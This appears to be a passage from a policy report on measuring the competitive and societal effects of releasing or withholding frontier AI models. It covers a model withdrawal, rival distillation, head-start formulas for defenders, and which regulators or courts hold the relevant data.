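Fable 5 users submitted 82% of their changes with that model while it was available, and under 1% during the withdrawal. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. Yet the acceptance rate for their changes was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), and they didn't submit fewer changes during the withdrawal.

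This evidence concerns users' work, not rival developers' research, and the acceptance rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, 93% of the group's changes were already accepted within a week, and in a sample that Hua checked, authors had accepted 95% of the changes themselves. A better model could have saved them time or improved their code without affecting the acceptance rate.

If the result carries over to other work, it weakens both sides' arguments. A release only somewhat better than what rivals can already use would give them little extra help with ordinary programming, and would give the public little experience that the previous model couldn't provide.

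The withdrawal also doesn't show what would have happened without a release, because rivals had already seen the models' test scores and had three days to collect Fable 5's answers. The withdrawal itself could lead European governments to fund their own models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the French president warned them against building on models that might be switched off overnight.

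Lifland writes in *Beware delaying public deployment* that the order may have delayed Anthropic's internal use of the model but did not delay development. A change in Anthropic's lead over those weeks could therefore reflect a slowdown at Anthropic, at its rivals or both.

The interruption was also far too short to cause a delay that anyone could detect in release dates. In the earlier example, where AI speeds up half of a rival's research, switching from the leader's model to the next-best one for 19 days would set the rival back about 18 hours. Even if AI could help with 95% of the research, the delay would be about three days.

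The restriction on GPT-5.6 has the same weakness, and it overlapped with the withdrawal of Fable 5, so their effects are hard to separate. Because the government restricted these models for being so capable, comparing them with weaker, unrestricted models would also confuse the effect of restriction with the effect of capability.

Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign ran from May to July, so the daily request counts for each model in Anthropic's access records could still show whether Alibaba switched to Opus 4.8 on 12 June, cut its requests or waited for Fable 5 to return. Its choice would indicate how much it valued the better model.

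Companies could learn more by choosing the length of each delay at random, but this would be slow if they measured only how soon rivals caught up. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an experiment needs about

16 × σ² / δ²

releases in each of its two groups, where σ is the ordinary variation in the outcome. Suppose catch-up times vary by two months and a delay changes them by one month. The experiment then needs 64 releases per group, or 128 in all. Three companies that each release a model every 15 weeks would take about 12 years. The two-month variation is invented, but it shows why records from inside companies would be more useful than more launch dates.

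### Measuring preparation

Applying the break-even formula also requires measuring how quickly society prepares with and without a release. Comparing groups that gained access at different times can help. About 50 organisations joined Anthropic's security programme in April 2026 and another 150 in June. Researchers could measure how long each group took to fix reported flaws, how soon users installed the patches and how many attacks succeeded. If early access helped, the April group should have done better on these measures before June, and the June group should have begun to catch up afterwards.

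The April group included some of the world's largest software companies, which might have improved faster anyway. Anthropic could avoid this problem in future by choosing at random which equally suitable applicants get access first. A later public release would then show whether opening the model to everyone speeds up fixes further.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a model of release decisions to show which measurements matter. If defenders alone have an AI model for W months, the head start protects them only if they finish deploying their defences before it ends and before attackers get an adequate substitute. Let m and k be the monthly rates at which defenders finish and attackers find a substitute, so that the average times are 1/m and 1/k. The probability that defenders finish in time is

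m / (m + k) × (1 − e^(−(m + k)W)).

The table applies this formula to a six-month head start, with invented times.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average time to find a substitute | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months | 90% |
| 1 month | 3 months | 75% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 30% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 18% |

A browser maker might be in the first row and a hospital with old equipment in the third, despite having the same head start. The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of how much preparation it allows. Commey recommends also measuring how many at-risk people the selected defenders protect, and how soon attackers and excluded defenders would each find a substitute. If attackers can steal or distil a model faster than a small charity can get permission to use it, a restriction may delay the charity more than the attackers.

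Laws are harder to compare between places because news crosses borders. China wrote rules in response to ChatGPT even though it wasn't officially available there, so comparing countries with and without it would understate the effect of its release. Researchers can still record when each rule takes effect and whether it reduces a particular harm, but they will learn more by comparing institutions under the same national law. New York City's schools, for example, blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban that May, while other districts never had one.

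For schools, researchers should measure whether marks still reflect what students know, not how many schools have an AI policy. They could retest some students under supervision and compare the results with those students' marks. Hospitals could hold drills and record how long they take to restore services after a simulated attack. Districts that block chatbots and hospitals that buy AI tools early differ from others in many ways, so researchers should compare how much each institution improved, not just its final score.

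Tests of whether public release prepares institutions should use a stronger model than the one they prepared with. A developer could give a trusted testing team its unreleased model. If institutions with earlier public access cope better with that model, that strengthens the case for release. If they cope only with the older model, or if a briefing and limited access work just as well, public release has added little.

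### Who could supply the missing data

Much of this evidence already exists, but the people who hold it have reasons to keep it private.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How researchers could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Training dates and computing budgets | Developers and cloud companies | Regulators' information requests |
| Reasons for changing plans or funding | Boards, managers and investors | Court documents and stock-market filings |
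| Distillers' use of each model | Developers that sell access | An audit covering several companies |
| Capability of unreleased models over time | Developers | Outside evaluators and government reviews |
| Patching times and successful attacks | Software makers, users and security agencies | Public vulnerability records and confidential surveys |

The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports even when it doesn't accuse them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI investments and partnerships. It could use a similar order to ask how their training plans changed after particular launches. The European Commission can request information it needs to check compliance with the AI Act, and developers must notify it of models above the Act's computing threshold. Those notifications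 could help date training runs, though the Commission's powers are for enforcing the Act, not for studying competition.

If government reviewers under the June 2026 executive order ran the same tests on every company's models, they could also record when each company reached a given capability, whether or not it released the model publicly. But officials would have to publish some of what they learned. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the directive against Anthropic's models is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so researchers can't check exactly what the government ordered.

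Court cases sometimes reveal plans that no company would publish. In 2025, the US government's case against Google over internet search made public an internal OpenAI strategy document about ChatGPT. Such documents show what managers thought at the time, but lawyers select them to win a case, so they rarely include the complete series of plans needed for the tests.

Chinese developers are mostly beyond the reach of these powers. Zhipu and MiniMax publish accounts because their shares trade in Hong Kong. Those accounts show research spending, but not when each training run began or what prompted it. American companies will therefore be the best documented, even though much of the concern about distillation is about Chinese ones.

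Companies might agree to disclose more if they could wait. A typical frontier model loses nearly all its market share within a year, so the training dates and budget of a two-year-old model would be of little use to a competitor. Its training methods might stay valuable longer, but most of these tests don't require them. An auditor could also combine several companies' records and publish only the averages, as long as the companies couldn't remove results they disliked.

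### Disagreements that would remain

Even complete data wouldn't produce a single answer. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to releasing weights with few restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best in some of them. Controlled access was best in 8% of cases when the assumptions varied within narrow ranges and in 32% when they varied within wide ones. The ranking depended at least as much on the benefits people attach to open access and the losses they fear from centralised control as on how quickly attackers could find a substitute.

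Some of those assumptions are value judgements. People could agree that a release would make a biological attack slightly more likely next year and an AI takeover slightly less likely within ten years. They could still disagree about how much weight to give the earlier danger, or how much certain benefit to give up to avoid a small chance of an irreversible disaster. Lifland thinks release looks good under most people's values, except for people who focus on human misuse in the next few weeks or months.

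People also disagree about whether it is bad for competitors to catch up. An American official may count a shorter lead over China as a loss even if society has at least as much time to prepare. Someone who mainly fears that one company or government will gain too much power may count the same change as a benefit. Better measurements could show how many months the lead had shrunk, but not whether that was a harm or a benefit of release.
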